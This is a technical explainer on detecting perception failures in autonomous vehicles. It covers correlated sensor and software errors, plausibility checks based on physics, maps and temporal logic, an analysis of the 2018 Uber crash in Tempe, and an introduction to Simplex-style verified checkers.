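Mobileye's argument is older than its two-subsystem design, and the original version allows for some dependence between subsystems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes three subsystems based on different technologies. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle follows the majority.

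They analyse misses and ghosts separately. In a safety-critical miss, the system treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a safety-critical ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, which can cause an accident if the vehicle brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it. For each type of error and each pair of subsystems, they assume that

P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities and c is a constant. Full independence would mean c = 1. The condition is one-sided because it only limits how often the subsystems fail together, and failing together less often than by chance does no harm.

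In a two-of-three vote, any of three pairs of subsystems can cause a miss, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total error probability is at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and c = 1, each subsystem needs an error rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes about 2 × 10⁵ hours of testing, compared with 3 × 10⁹ hours for testing the whole system directly. Even with c = 100, it would take only about 2 × 10⁶ hours.

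A small c is expected because the sensors have different weaknesses, such as bad weather for cameras and irrelevant metal objects for radar. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the camera tends to miss objects in fog, whereas the lidar tends to report ghost objects because its light reflects off particles in the air. These are different types of error, so they do not count as a joint failure.

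This is plausible for light fog, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer no measurements. Heavy snow in Zhang and colleagues' simulation is a counterexample, because it made both types of detector miss objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect an affected subsystem to require slow driving in such conditions, which makes a false emergency stop less dangerous. But this works only if the subsystem detects that its view is poor.

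### What correlation does to the joint failure rate

The correlation r between two channels' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. With failure probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The shuttle's camera misses 1% of pedestrians and its lidar 2%. If r = 0.5, the square root is about 0.0139, so

P(both fail) ≈ 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.0139 ≈ 0.0072

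Of 10,000 pedestrians, the camera misses 100, and the lidar misses 72 of those same 100. Adding the lidar under an OR rule therefore detects only the other 28. The joint miss rate is 0.0072, which is 36 times the 0.0002 expected if the two sensors failed independently.

The same correlation does more damage when the channels are better:

| Correlation r | Both miss, at miss rates of 0.01 and 0.02 | Both fail, at failure rates of 10⁻⁴ each |
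|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 0.00034 (1.7 times as often) | 10⁻⁶ (100 times) |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 (8 times) | 10⁻⁵ (1,000 times) |
| 0.5 | 0.0072 (36 times) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (5,000 times) |

For two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, a correlation that most researchers would call negligible reduces the expected benefit by a factor of 100. The factors in brackets are the values of c in the one-sided condition, so a value of c from a mediocre pair of channels cannot be used for a good pair. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a correlation of 0.01 between two networks raises the number of test images needed from 52 million to 37 billion.

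### Programs and networks from separate developers

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested software engineers' hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing their work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

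Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable gave correct results for 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

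Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of using several versions by assuming that the versions fail independently. Several versions may still be better than one. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. The programs had 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Their figures imply that this average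 would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

Neural networks also have this problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of small photos of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights. The basic architecture had two convolutional layers, which search an image for local patterns, and the alternative had three. To give the two networks different training images, the researchers split each dataset into separate halves. Networks that shared training images also used only half the dataset, so that the amount of training data was equal.

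When two networks shared training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR10. Training them on separate data reduced it to 0.57–0.58 on EMNIST and 0.65–0.66 on CIFAR10, while changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. On EMNIST, networks trained on separate data each misread about 10% of the letters. Given the correlation between their errors, if one misread a letter, the chance that the other did too was about 62%.

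Difficult images are an obvious explanation for the correlated errors, so Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. For networks with separate data, the correlation fell to about 0.25 on the images with the highest uncertainty. It was close to 1 on those with the lowest, so when one confident network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled images would produce this pattern, since both networks would be marked wrong for classifying them correctly, but Gottschalk and colleagues did not check for mislabelling.

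Training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes helped only a little. On EMNIST, mild pressure reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. Strong pressure brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

In another experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. Their errors were less correlated, at about 0.25 on average, without any special training. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlation is hard to reduce below 0.5 when networks share a sensor, and that even their lowest correlations would cut the required test data by at most a factor of ten. They also note that their findings do not apply directly to physically different sensors such as camera, lidar and radar.

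### Measurements with camera and lidar

A more recent study covers two of these sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. They do not report correlations, but their counts are enough to calculate them:

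| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlation is clearly positive at every distance. Close to the vehicle, it is much lower than the correlation between networks that share a sensor, which supports using different sensors. But a correlation of 0.16 is far too high to justify multiplying small failure rates. If two channels with failure rates of 10⁻⁴ had the same correlation, they would fail together about 1,600 times as often as independent channels.

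Nobody can tell from these data whether it would stay the same. The miss rates are far higher than a driverless vehicle could tolerate, partly because the labels include distant and hidden objects. The criterion is also strict for small objects, because a detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled one enough when viewed from above. A detector that places a 70 cm wide pedestrian 40 cm too far away scores a miss, although the shuttle would brake anyway. The study covers only misses, and Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work.

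Distance explains part of the overall correlation of 0.40, since far objects are hard for both sensors. Any mixture of easy and difficult conditions raises the overall correlation in this way. Suppose the shuttle drives in fog 10% of the time. Its camera and lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% in clear air, and their misses are independent within each condition. Each sensor misses 1.09% on average, so the joint miss rate would be about 0.00012 if their misses were also independent overall. The real rate is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.001, about eight times as high.

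*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats the scenario as a common cause of sensor failures and estimates each sensor's performance separately for each scenario. Engineers can then multiply the sensors' failure probabilities within each scenario and average the results across scenarios. This removes only the dependence that the chosen scenarios capture, so two sensors may still miss the same half-hidden child on a clear day.

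### Measuring dependence on recorded drives

Engineers can make the same kind of measurement on their own vehicles. They run each channel on the same recordings, before fusion, and compare its detections with reference labels. They then count the relevant objects detected by both channels, only the first, only the second, and neither. These four counts give each channel's miss rate, the joint miss rate and r. They need to count false alarms separately.

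Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show that counting failures per image is too crude. An image with ten objects counts as a failure even if a detector misses only one, so two detectors that each miss a different object appear to fail together, although between them they found every object. Nagao and Machida therefore count errors per object. Errors that all detectors share set an upper limit on reliability, because no voting rule can correct them.

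Counting every image separately also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If both channels miss a pedestrian for three seconds at ten images a second, the count is 30 joint misses, but there was only one event. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that even different nuScenes scenes are not independent if they come from the same drive. It is safer to count encounters and to treat each drive as a single block when calculating uncertainty.

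Even then, joint failures are so rare that the estimate is often imprecise. Suppose the shuttle records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and its two channels miss 1% and 2% of them, as before. Independent channels would produce two joint misses on average. If engineers observe exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the channels could still fail together more than three times as often as independent ones would. If they observe none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/10,000 = 0.0003 for the joint miss rate, which is still above the independent value of 0.0002. Seventy joint misses, however, would be clear evidence of dependence.

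A small test can thus expose strong dependence, but it cannot prove near-independence. For two channels with failure rates of 10⁻⁴, near-independence means that the correlation r between their failures is at most about 10⁻⁴. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that confirming this takes roughly 3 × 10⁸ observations, as many as testing the whole system directly, because the uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

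Another obstacle is that reference labels are expensive. Berk (2018) proposes estimating sensor error rates from the redundancy between sensors, and *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* examines a method of this kind that could learn from a whole fleet. However, unlabelled data contain no record of an object that every sensor misses, so any estimate of joint misses depends on assumptions.

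Biologists use the simplest such estimate to count animals they have not caught. It assumes that the two sensors miss objects independently. It multiplies the number of objects found only by the first sensor by the number found only by the second, then divides by the number found by both. For Cao and colleagues' data, this gives 8.6 × 22.4/37.8 ≈ 5% of objects missed by both sensors, whereas the true figure was 31%. More complex models can include dependence, as *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* does when planning test drives, but engineers still need some labelled data to estimate its strength.

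Until they have better evidence, engineers should base the safety case on the upper limit for the joint failure rate, not on the product of the channels' separate rates. In the example with no joint misses, they could claim a rate of 0.0003 per encounter, which is much lower than the camera's 0.01 and doesn't assume that the channels fail independently.

### Shared causes to look for

Since statistics cannot rule out rare joint failures, engineers also have to search the design for their causes:

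| Shared cause | How it can defeat several channels | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every network lacks examples of the same object, such as a person in a wheelchair | Compare the datasets for common gaps and test with rare objects |
| Labels | Annotators overlook people who are hard to see, and all networks learn to ignore them | Have a second team label a sample, using each sensor's data separately |
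| Weather | Heavy snow blocks both camera and lidar | Calculate joint miss rates for each type of weather |
| Mounting | A bump moves a bracket that holds both sensors | Compare positions with a map or a sensor mounted elsewhere |
| Clock | A wrong shared clock gives every measurement the wrong time | Compare it with an independent time source |
| Power | One blown fuse switches off two sensors | Trace the wiring and disconnect each supply in turn |

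Some of these causes leave no sign in the individual sensors. Possenti and colleagues point out that after a calibration fault, each sensor still appears healthy while its data are in the wrong place, and that giving one sensor less weight does not correct the offset. They also warn of software that freezes or delays data before fusion. At 10 m/s, a 0.1 s delay shifts the measured position of a stationary obstacle by a metre relative to the shuttle. If the same delay affects camera and lidar, both will give the same wrong position.

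Engineers should study each joint failure in the recordings individually, because even one may reveal a cause that will recur. They should also check that the channels' capabilities overlap. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors, and notes that a capability can be insufficient in one area around the vehicle while working elsewhere. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera found a smaller share of objects than the lidar, by 7 percentage points in front of the vehicle and 20 points behind it. A camera that is an adequate backup for the lidar when the shuttle drives forwards may therefore be a poor one when it reverses.

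## Checking outputs against physics, history, maps and known structure

Engineers can catch some errors without a second channel, because the network's output contradicts known facts about the world. For example, pedestrians do not move at 100 km/h, and cars do not drive through buildings. A plausibility check based on such a fact usually needs only a little arithmetic per object, and it works with any network because it uses only the output.

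### From a dangerous error to a rule

Engineers build a check in four steps:

1. List the output errors that could cause harm.
2. For each error, find a fact that it would violate.
3. Turn the fact into a rule, with a tolerance for measurement error.
4. Decide what happens to an output that breaks the rule.

The list should include how large an error has to be before it matters. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) sets two benchmarks: a position error of 1 m, which can place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road, and a speed error of 3 m/s, which is about the difference between a pedestrian standing still and one moving.

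The response to a violation can be to delete, flag or distrust the output. Deleting an object makes sense only if the violation shows that nothing dangerous is there. Flagging keeps the object and raises an alarm. Distrusting also keeps it, but replaces the doubtful value with a cautious one. The shuttle's engineers might start with these rules:

| Dangerous error | Fact | Rule | If an object breaks the rule |
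|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost pedestrian in the lane | Solid objects reflect laser light | A pedestrian within 30 m has at least five lidar points | Flag it and slow down until more data arrive |
| Wrong distance | Almost nobody is taller than 2.3 m | The height implied by box and distance is below 2.5 m | Keep it and assume the shortest distance that fits |
| Wrong speed | Nobody runs faster than about 12.5 m/s | The speed between images is below 15 m/s | Keep it and ignore the measured speed |
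| Pedestrian lost between images | People do not vanish | A pedestrian in the middle of the view is still on the list in the next image | Keep it at its predicted position for half a second |

These responses all keep the implausible output. Deleting it is appropriate when the error cannot hide a real hazard, for example when a car is reported 10 m above the road.

### Size and position

A camera image shows an object's height in pixels, and its real height follows from similar triangles:

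height = height in pixels × distance / focal length in pixels

Suppose the network reports a pedestrian 60 m ahead with a box 100 pixels tall, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The pedestrian would then be 100 × 60/1,000 = 6 m tall. Measurement error does not explain this, because even if the box is 10 pixels too tall and the distance 5% too long, the object is still about 5.1 m tall.

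The check cannot determine whether the network has misclassified a tall road sign as a person or estimated the distance incorrectly. Deleting the box would be the worst response because it may contain a real person. A person 1.8 m tall who fills 100 pixels is 1,000 × 1.8/100 = 18 m away, barely outside the shuttle's stopping distance of 17.5 m.

The distance also has to come from an independent measurement, such as lidar. If the software infers it from the box by assuming that people are 1.7 m tall, the calculated height will always be 1.7 m and the check will never fail.

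Software can also learn the usual sizes and positions of objects from data. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one method that learns the standard size of a bounding box at each location. Another method, for objects that move periodically, as on a production line, estimates how probable a box is at a given place and time and discards improbable ones. Discarding boxes this way is easier to justify in a factory than on a street, where a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere.

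### Motion between images

If a pedestrian's position changes by 3 m in 0.1 s, the implied speed is 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Whether this proves an error depends on how accurate the positions are. With lidar positions accurate to 0.1 m, the speed is uncertain by about √2 × 0.1/0.1 ≈ 1.4 m/s, so 30 m/s is clearly impossible. With camera positions accurate to 1 m, the uncertainty is 14 m/s, and a pedestrian standing still can appear to move fast enough to fail the check. Comparing images half a second apart reduces the uncertainty to 2.8 m/s, but the shuttle travels 5 m in that time.

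A likely cause of such a jump is that the tracker, the software that follows objects from image to image, has attached one person's identity to another person standing 3 m away. Both people are real, and only the estimated speed is wrong.

Buerkle and colleagues, at Intel Labs, combined a motion check with a lidar check. The motion check estimates each object's acceleration and turn rate from successive measurements. It raises an alarm if the acceleration exceeds 7 m/s² in either direction, if the object turns faster than 90° in 0.2 s, or if its new position lies too far from the predicted one. The smallest sudden speed error it can detect over a short interval δt is

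dv = a × δt + √2 × Δv

where a is the acceleration limit and Δv the uncertainty of each speed measurement. With a = 7 m/s², δt = 0.1 s and Δv = 1 m/s, this gives about 2.1 m/s.

The lidar check divides the ground around the car into square cells and calculates from the point cloud how likely each one is to contain an obstacle. If no cell inside a reported object reaches a probability of 0.8, the object is probably a ghost. If a cell exceeds 0.8 and no reported object covers it, the network has probably missed something.

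To measure what each check detects, Buerkle and colleagues took correct object lists from a driving simulator and added errors to them:

| Added error | Lidar check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | Detects it from 0.7 m with 0.5 m cells, or 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells | Does not detect it |
| Occasional position jump | Similar to a constant offset | Detects over 95% of jumps above 0.4 m if they are rare |
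| Constant speed error | Does not detect it | Detects it from 6 m/s |
| Occasional speed error | Does not detect it | Detects it from 2 m/s |

The motion check is weakest against persistent errors. If the network always places an object 1 m too far away, the object still appears to move normally. A constant speed error produces no false acceleration, only a growing gap between the predicted and measured positions, so the check detects it only once it reaches 6 m/s. That is twice the 3 m/s benchmark, so the monitor could accept a standing pedestrian whom the network constantly reports as moving at jogging speed.

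These results measure sensitivity to errors that the researchers chose, and a real detector may make different ones. On real lidar recordings from nuScenes, the lidar check detected about 90% of large position offsets and missed the rest because some objects were hidden from the lidar. The check is also less reliable when an error moves an object closer to the car, although such errors mostly make the car more cautious.

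The motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If that rate applies to each object at each update, a street with 30 objects and ten updates a second could produce more than one false alarm a second. Both checks take little computing time. On an Intel Atom processor, of a type that manufacturers could certify for safety functions, the lidar check took 18 ms on average and the motion check 13 ms.

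Motion checks can also expose deliberate attacks. An attacker can feed false signals to a lidar so that it registers a car that is not there, but making the fake car move realistically is harder. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares detected objects with those expected from earlier motion. The prototype reached a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for fake cars, at 41 updates a second. The paper left smaller objects, which would include pedestrians, for future work.

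### Maps and surroundings

A map can reveal errors that checks on size and motion miss, such as when a drone's camera network reports a car of normal size and speed in the middle of a lake. A second sensor could also catch this error, but it would add weight and use battery power, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center chose a map instead. *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS* (Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues, 2025) describes their monitor for unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), which scores fixed and moving objects separately.

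For fixed objects, one network assigns every pixel of the aerial image to a category such as "street" or "building". Satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 5 m, so the monitor first shifts the image across the map until the two match best. It then compares them pixel by pixel, giving 0 where the categories differ and up to 1 where they match. Matching pixels score highest in the middle of an object and lower towards its edges, where such networks make more mistakes.

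Pedestrians and vehicles are not on the map, so the monitor scores them by their surroundings. Before the flight, engineers specify how likely each type of object is near each type of map feature. In the researchers' example, a person on the pavement has a likelihood of 80% and a person on top of a building 10%. The monitor averages these values over the relevant features within a set radius, for instance 3 m:

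plausibility = sum of the likelihoods / number of features with a likelihood above zero

If only these two features lie within 3 m, a detected person scores (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 whether they stand on the pavement beside the building or on the edge of its roof. The average therefore removes the distinction between the two likelihoods. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that they set the likelihoods by hand and that other formulas may work better. The monitor is a concept, and they have not yet measured whether it improves safety.

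The drone carries a camera partly to detect changes since the map was made, such as a flooded river or a rebuilt house. The monitor gives these pixels a score of 0 even if the network is right. A low score should therefore make the drone choose a route that is safe according to both the map and the camera.

### Parts, wholes and other sensors

Engineers can also derive rules from the fixed arrangement of an object's parts. A wheel usually belongs to a vehicle, so if a separate detector finds two wheels where the object list contains no vehicle, the primary network may have missed one.

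Anatomy provides similar rules in medicine. Some networks outline the heart in magnetic resonance images by assigning each pixel to a structure. In a cross-section through the middle of the heart, a closed ring of muscle surrounds the cavity of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body. An outline in which this cavity touches the lung is wrong, however high the network's scores are. Software can detect this error by checking that every pixel next to the cavity belongs to the muscle.

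The left and right ventricles normally pump nearly the same amount of blood per beat, so their volumes can also be checked against each other. Suppose the outlines show the left ventricle shrinking from 150 to 60 ml and the right one from 160 to 110 ml. The implied amounts are 90 and 50 ml, so at least one outline is probably wrong. But a leaking heart valve or a hole in the wall between the ventricles can cause a real difference. These rules fail in people who particularly need an accurate scan, so when a rule is violated, a doctor should review the images instead of software correcting the outlines automatically.

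The most direct check is to compare the output with that of another sensor, if the vehicle has one. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that checks whether a camera network and a lidar network report consistent objects near the vehicle. The monitor calculates a region of interest from the vehicle's speed, steering angle and dimensions, compares the two lists of objects within that region, and outputs a single flag, "valid" or "not valid".

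Limiting the comparison to this region avoids alarms about disagreements that do not matter, such as one about a parked car 80 m away in a side street. But the flag does not show which sensor is wrong, so the vehicle has to assume the reported obstacle is real. Aslam and colleagues tried the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and evaluated it only qualitatively.

### How much a failed check counts

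With a dozen checks per object, engineers need a way to combine the results. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) built the checks into late fusion for roadside sensors. They combined the results using the Dempster–Shafer method, with the options "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown".

Each check produces a factor between 0 and 1, and the factors form two groups. Group A covers whether the sensor was in a position to detect the object at all: its general reliability, whether the object is within its field of view, and whether another object blocks the line of sight. Group B covers whether the object itself makes sense: how steadily the tracker has followed it, whether it is on the road, and whether its size, height above the road and speed are possible. If A and B are the products of the factors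 in each group,

exists = A × B
does not exist = A × (1 − B)
unknown = 1 − A

A low B is evidence that the object does not exist, but if A is low, that is only evidence that the sensor's report is uninformative. The probability that the object exists equals the "exists" share plus half of the "unknown" share.

Suppose a radar with a reliability of 0.9 reports a well-tracked object 3.5 m outside the road boundary. The tracking factor is 0.99. The map factor is e^(−3.5/3.5) ≈ 0.37, because belief decays exponentially with distance from the road, measured in lane widths of 3.5 m. B is therefore about 0.36, which gives shares of 0.33 for "exists", 0.57 for "does not exist" and 0.10 for "unknown", and an existence probability of 0.38. If the same radar reports an object directly behind a lorry, A is 0 and all the belief is assigned to "unknown", so the report has no influence and the result depends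 on the other sensors.

These rules affect the two worked examples differently. A height of 6 m exceeds the general limit of 5 m, which multiplies B by e^(−1/5) ≈ 0.82, only a small reduction. A pedestrian moving at 30 m/s is within the general speed limit of 80 m/s but fails a separate check, which treats anything less than 2 m wide and long as implausible above 20 m/s. All belief in its existence then moves to "unknown". This is sensible because a fast car can appear small when a lorry hides most of it.

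Geissler and colleagues also used the checks to find faulty sensors. They simulated 12 radars along 600 m of motorway and rotated one by a few degrees. The average probability of existence dropped along the affected stretch, and the rotated radar missed more objects that its neighbours reported.

When one radar's tracker was set to accept objects too readily, it produced ghosts, and apparent misses rose at the neighbouring radars because they could not confirm the ghosts. Replacing the sensors with the most misses would have removed two healthy ones. At a simulated junction with two lidars, a large patch of mud on one of them also left a recognisable pattern. The method assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time and averages over 5 s intervals, so it is better suited to scheduling repairs than to emergency braking. The simulations show which patterns each fault leaves, but not how often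 the method would find faults on a real road.

### Rules over time

The rule "a pedestrian must not vanish" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify how many images may pass without a detection, what happens if the camera pauses, or whether a change of class counts as vanishing. Such rules can be written precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and software can translate the formulas into monitors. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a version made for perception, whose formulas can refer to time limits and to an object's identity, class, confidence score and bounding box.

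A simple rule against vanishing objects is

□ ∀i (listed(i) → ○ listed(i) ∧ ○○ listed(i))

The square means "at all times", ∀i means "for every object i", the arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and each circle means "in the next image". In words, every object on the list must still be there in each of the next two images.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) contains a requirement like this that applies only if both images arrive within 1 s. The time limit prevents a pause in the camera feed from counting as a vanished object. However, it also means that a frozen camera never violates the requirement, so engineers need a separate check for missing images. They also have to exempt objects at the edge of the view, or the monitor will raise an alarm whenever someone walks out of the picture.

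Rules about confidence scores need exact wording. Suppose a rule forbids a car's score from falling by more than 10% within 2 s, and the scores in three successive images from that period are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64. The last score is acceptable compared with the first, because 90% of 0.7 is 0.63, but too low compared with the second, because 90% of 0.9 is 0.81. The monitor therefore has to compare every pair of images taken within 2 s of each other, not only each image with the one in which the car first appeared.

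The same work also requires that a new object receive a class within 1 s and keep that class until the object disappears. A missing class violates this rule only after the 1 s has passed, by which time the shuttle has travelled 10 m. Shorter limits give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports flight tests in which monitors based on formal rules safeguarded drones and their machine-learning components. The experiments include an autonomous landing on a ship.

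### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A rule about stable classes would have had plenty to detect on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo modified by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with an operator behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system recorded no sensor failures. It detected the woman 5.6 s before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

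| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
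| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary, and it generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. But after each change of class the system had only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

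Each output was plausible by itself, since a bicycle travelling along the next lane is not unusual. But the sequence was impossible, because vehicles do not turn into bicycles. A rule forbidding changes of class would have flagged the object 5.2 s before impact.

A flag alone might not have helped, because a car cannot brake for every distant object whose class changes. The useful response would have been to distrust the class and keep the positions. The car was still about 50 m away 2.6 s before impact. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, and within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop.

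The system detected the emergency only 1.2 s before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By then, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the design did not provide for full braking just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

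The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and braked more than 4 s before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation included all the changes at once, so it does not show how much keeping the past positions contributed.

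Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Errors that pass and truths that fail

Plausibility checks miss most wrong outputs because they catch only impossible ones. A falsely detected pedestrian of normal height standing at a crossing satisfies every rule about size, motion and location. So does a real pedestrian whom the network places 3 m too far away in every image, unless another sensor provides the distance.

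Missed objects are a greater problem. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, notes that a checker that runs only when the network reports an object can detect only false positives. In the earlier example of perfect calibration, a perfect check of the 40 reported boxes would remove the four false positives but leave all 64 missed objects undetected.

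Detecting a person missing from the object list requires information from outside the list, such as the lidar cells in Buerkle and colleagues' monitor or the output of a simpler, verified obstacle detector. *TRIM* (2026) instead checks a lidar network's internal activations over time for signs of missed objects. Confidence and novelty detectors also don't need rules about reported objects.

Some real objects break plausibility rules. A minimum height of 80 cm for pedestrians removes many false detections of bags and bollards, but it also removes a person who has fallen in the road. Uber's software contained a similar assumption, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people during tests. Engineers should therefore test each rule on recordings of rare but real cases. When an object breaks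 a rule, the system should stop trusting attributes such as its speed before it removes the object from the list.

### Vision-language models as checkers

Engineers cannot write a rule for every unusual object, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models as checkers. These are large networks, trained on images and text, that can answer questions about a picture. Such a model might recognise a person on stilts as a person even when a fixed height limit would reject the detection.

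*AutoAgent0* (2026) combines this approach with conventional checks. It compares camera and lidar observations to find discrepancies, and a vision-language model judges whether the detected objects make sense in the scene. The system then removes false detections and adds missed objects before it checks whether the planned path is safe. If it checked the path first, it could approve driving into a person it had failed to detect.

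A vision-language model used as a checker can make the same kinds of error as the network it checks. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* that these models can invent traffic objects and overlook real ones. They propose a procedure for comparing models during development, before a manufacturer relies on one.

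Some driving systems now use a related type of model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. If the text mentions stopping for a pedestrian and the path continues at full speed, something is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested this idea and found that false alarms are common and that reliability varies with the type of driving decision. Some unsafe paths also agreed with the reasoning, so the check cannot catch them. This can happen when a model overlooks a pedestrian, describes an empty road and then drives along it.

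## Using a simpler, verified component as the checker

A vision-language model is at least as hard to verify as the network it checks. Engineers can instead choose a checker simple enough that they can prove what it will do. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, takes this approach. A capable but unverified component, such as a neural network, runs the system in normal operation. A simpler, verified component can do less but can keep the system safe, and a monitor switches between the two.

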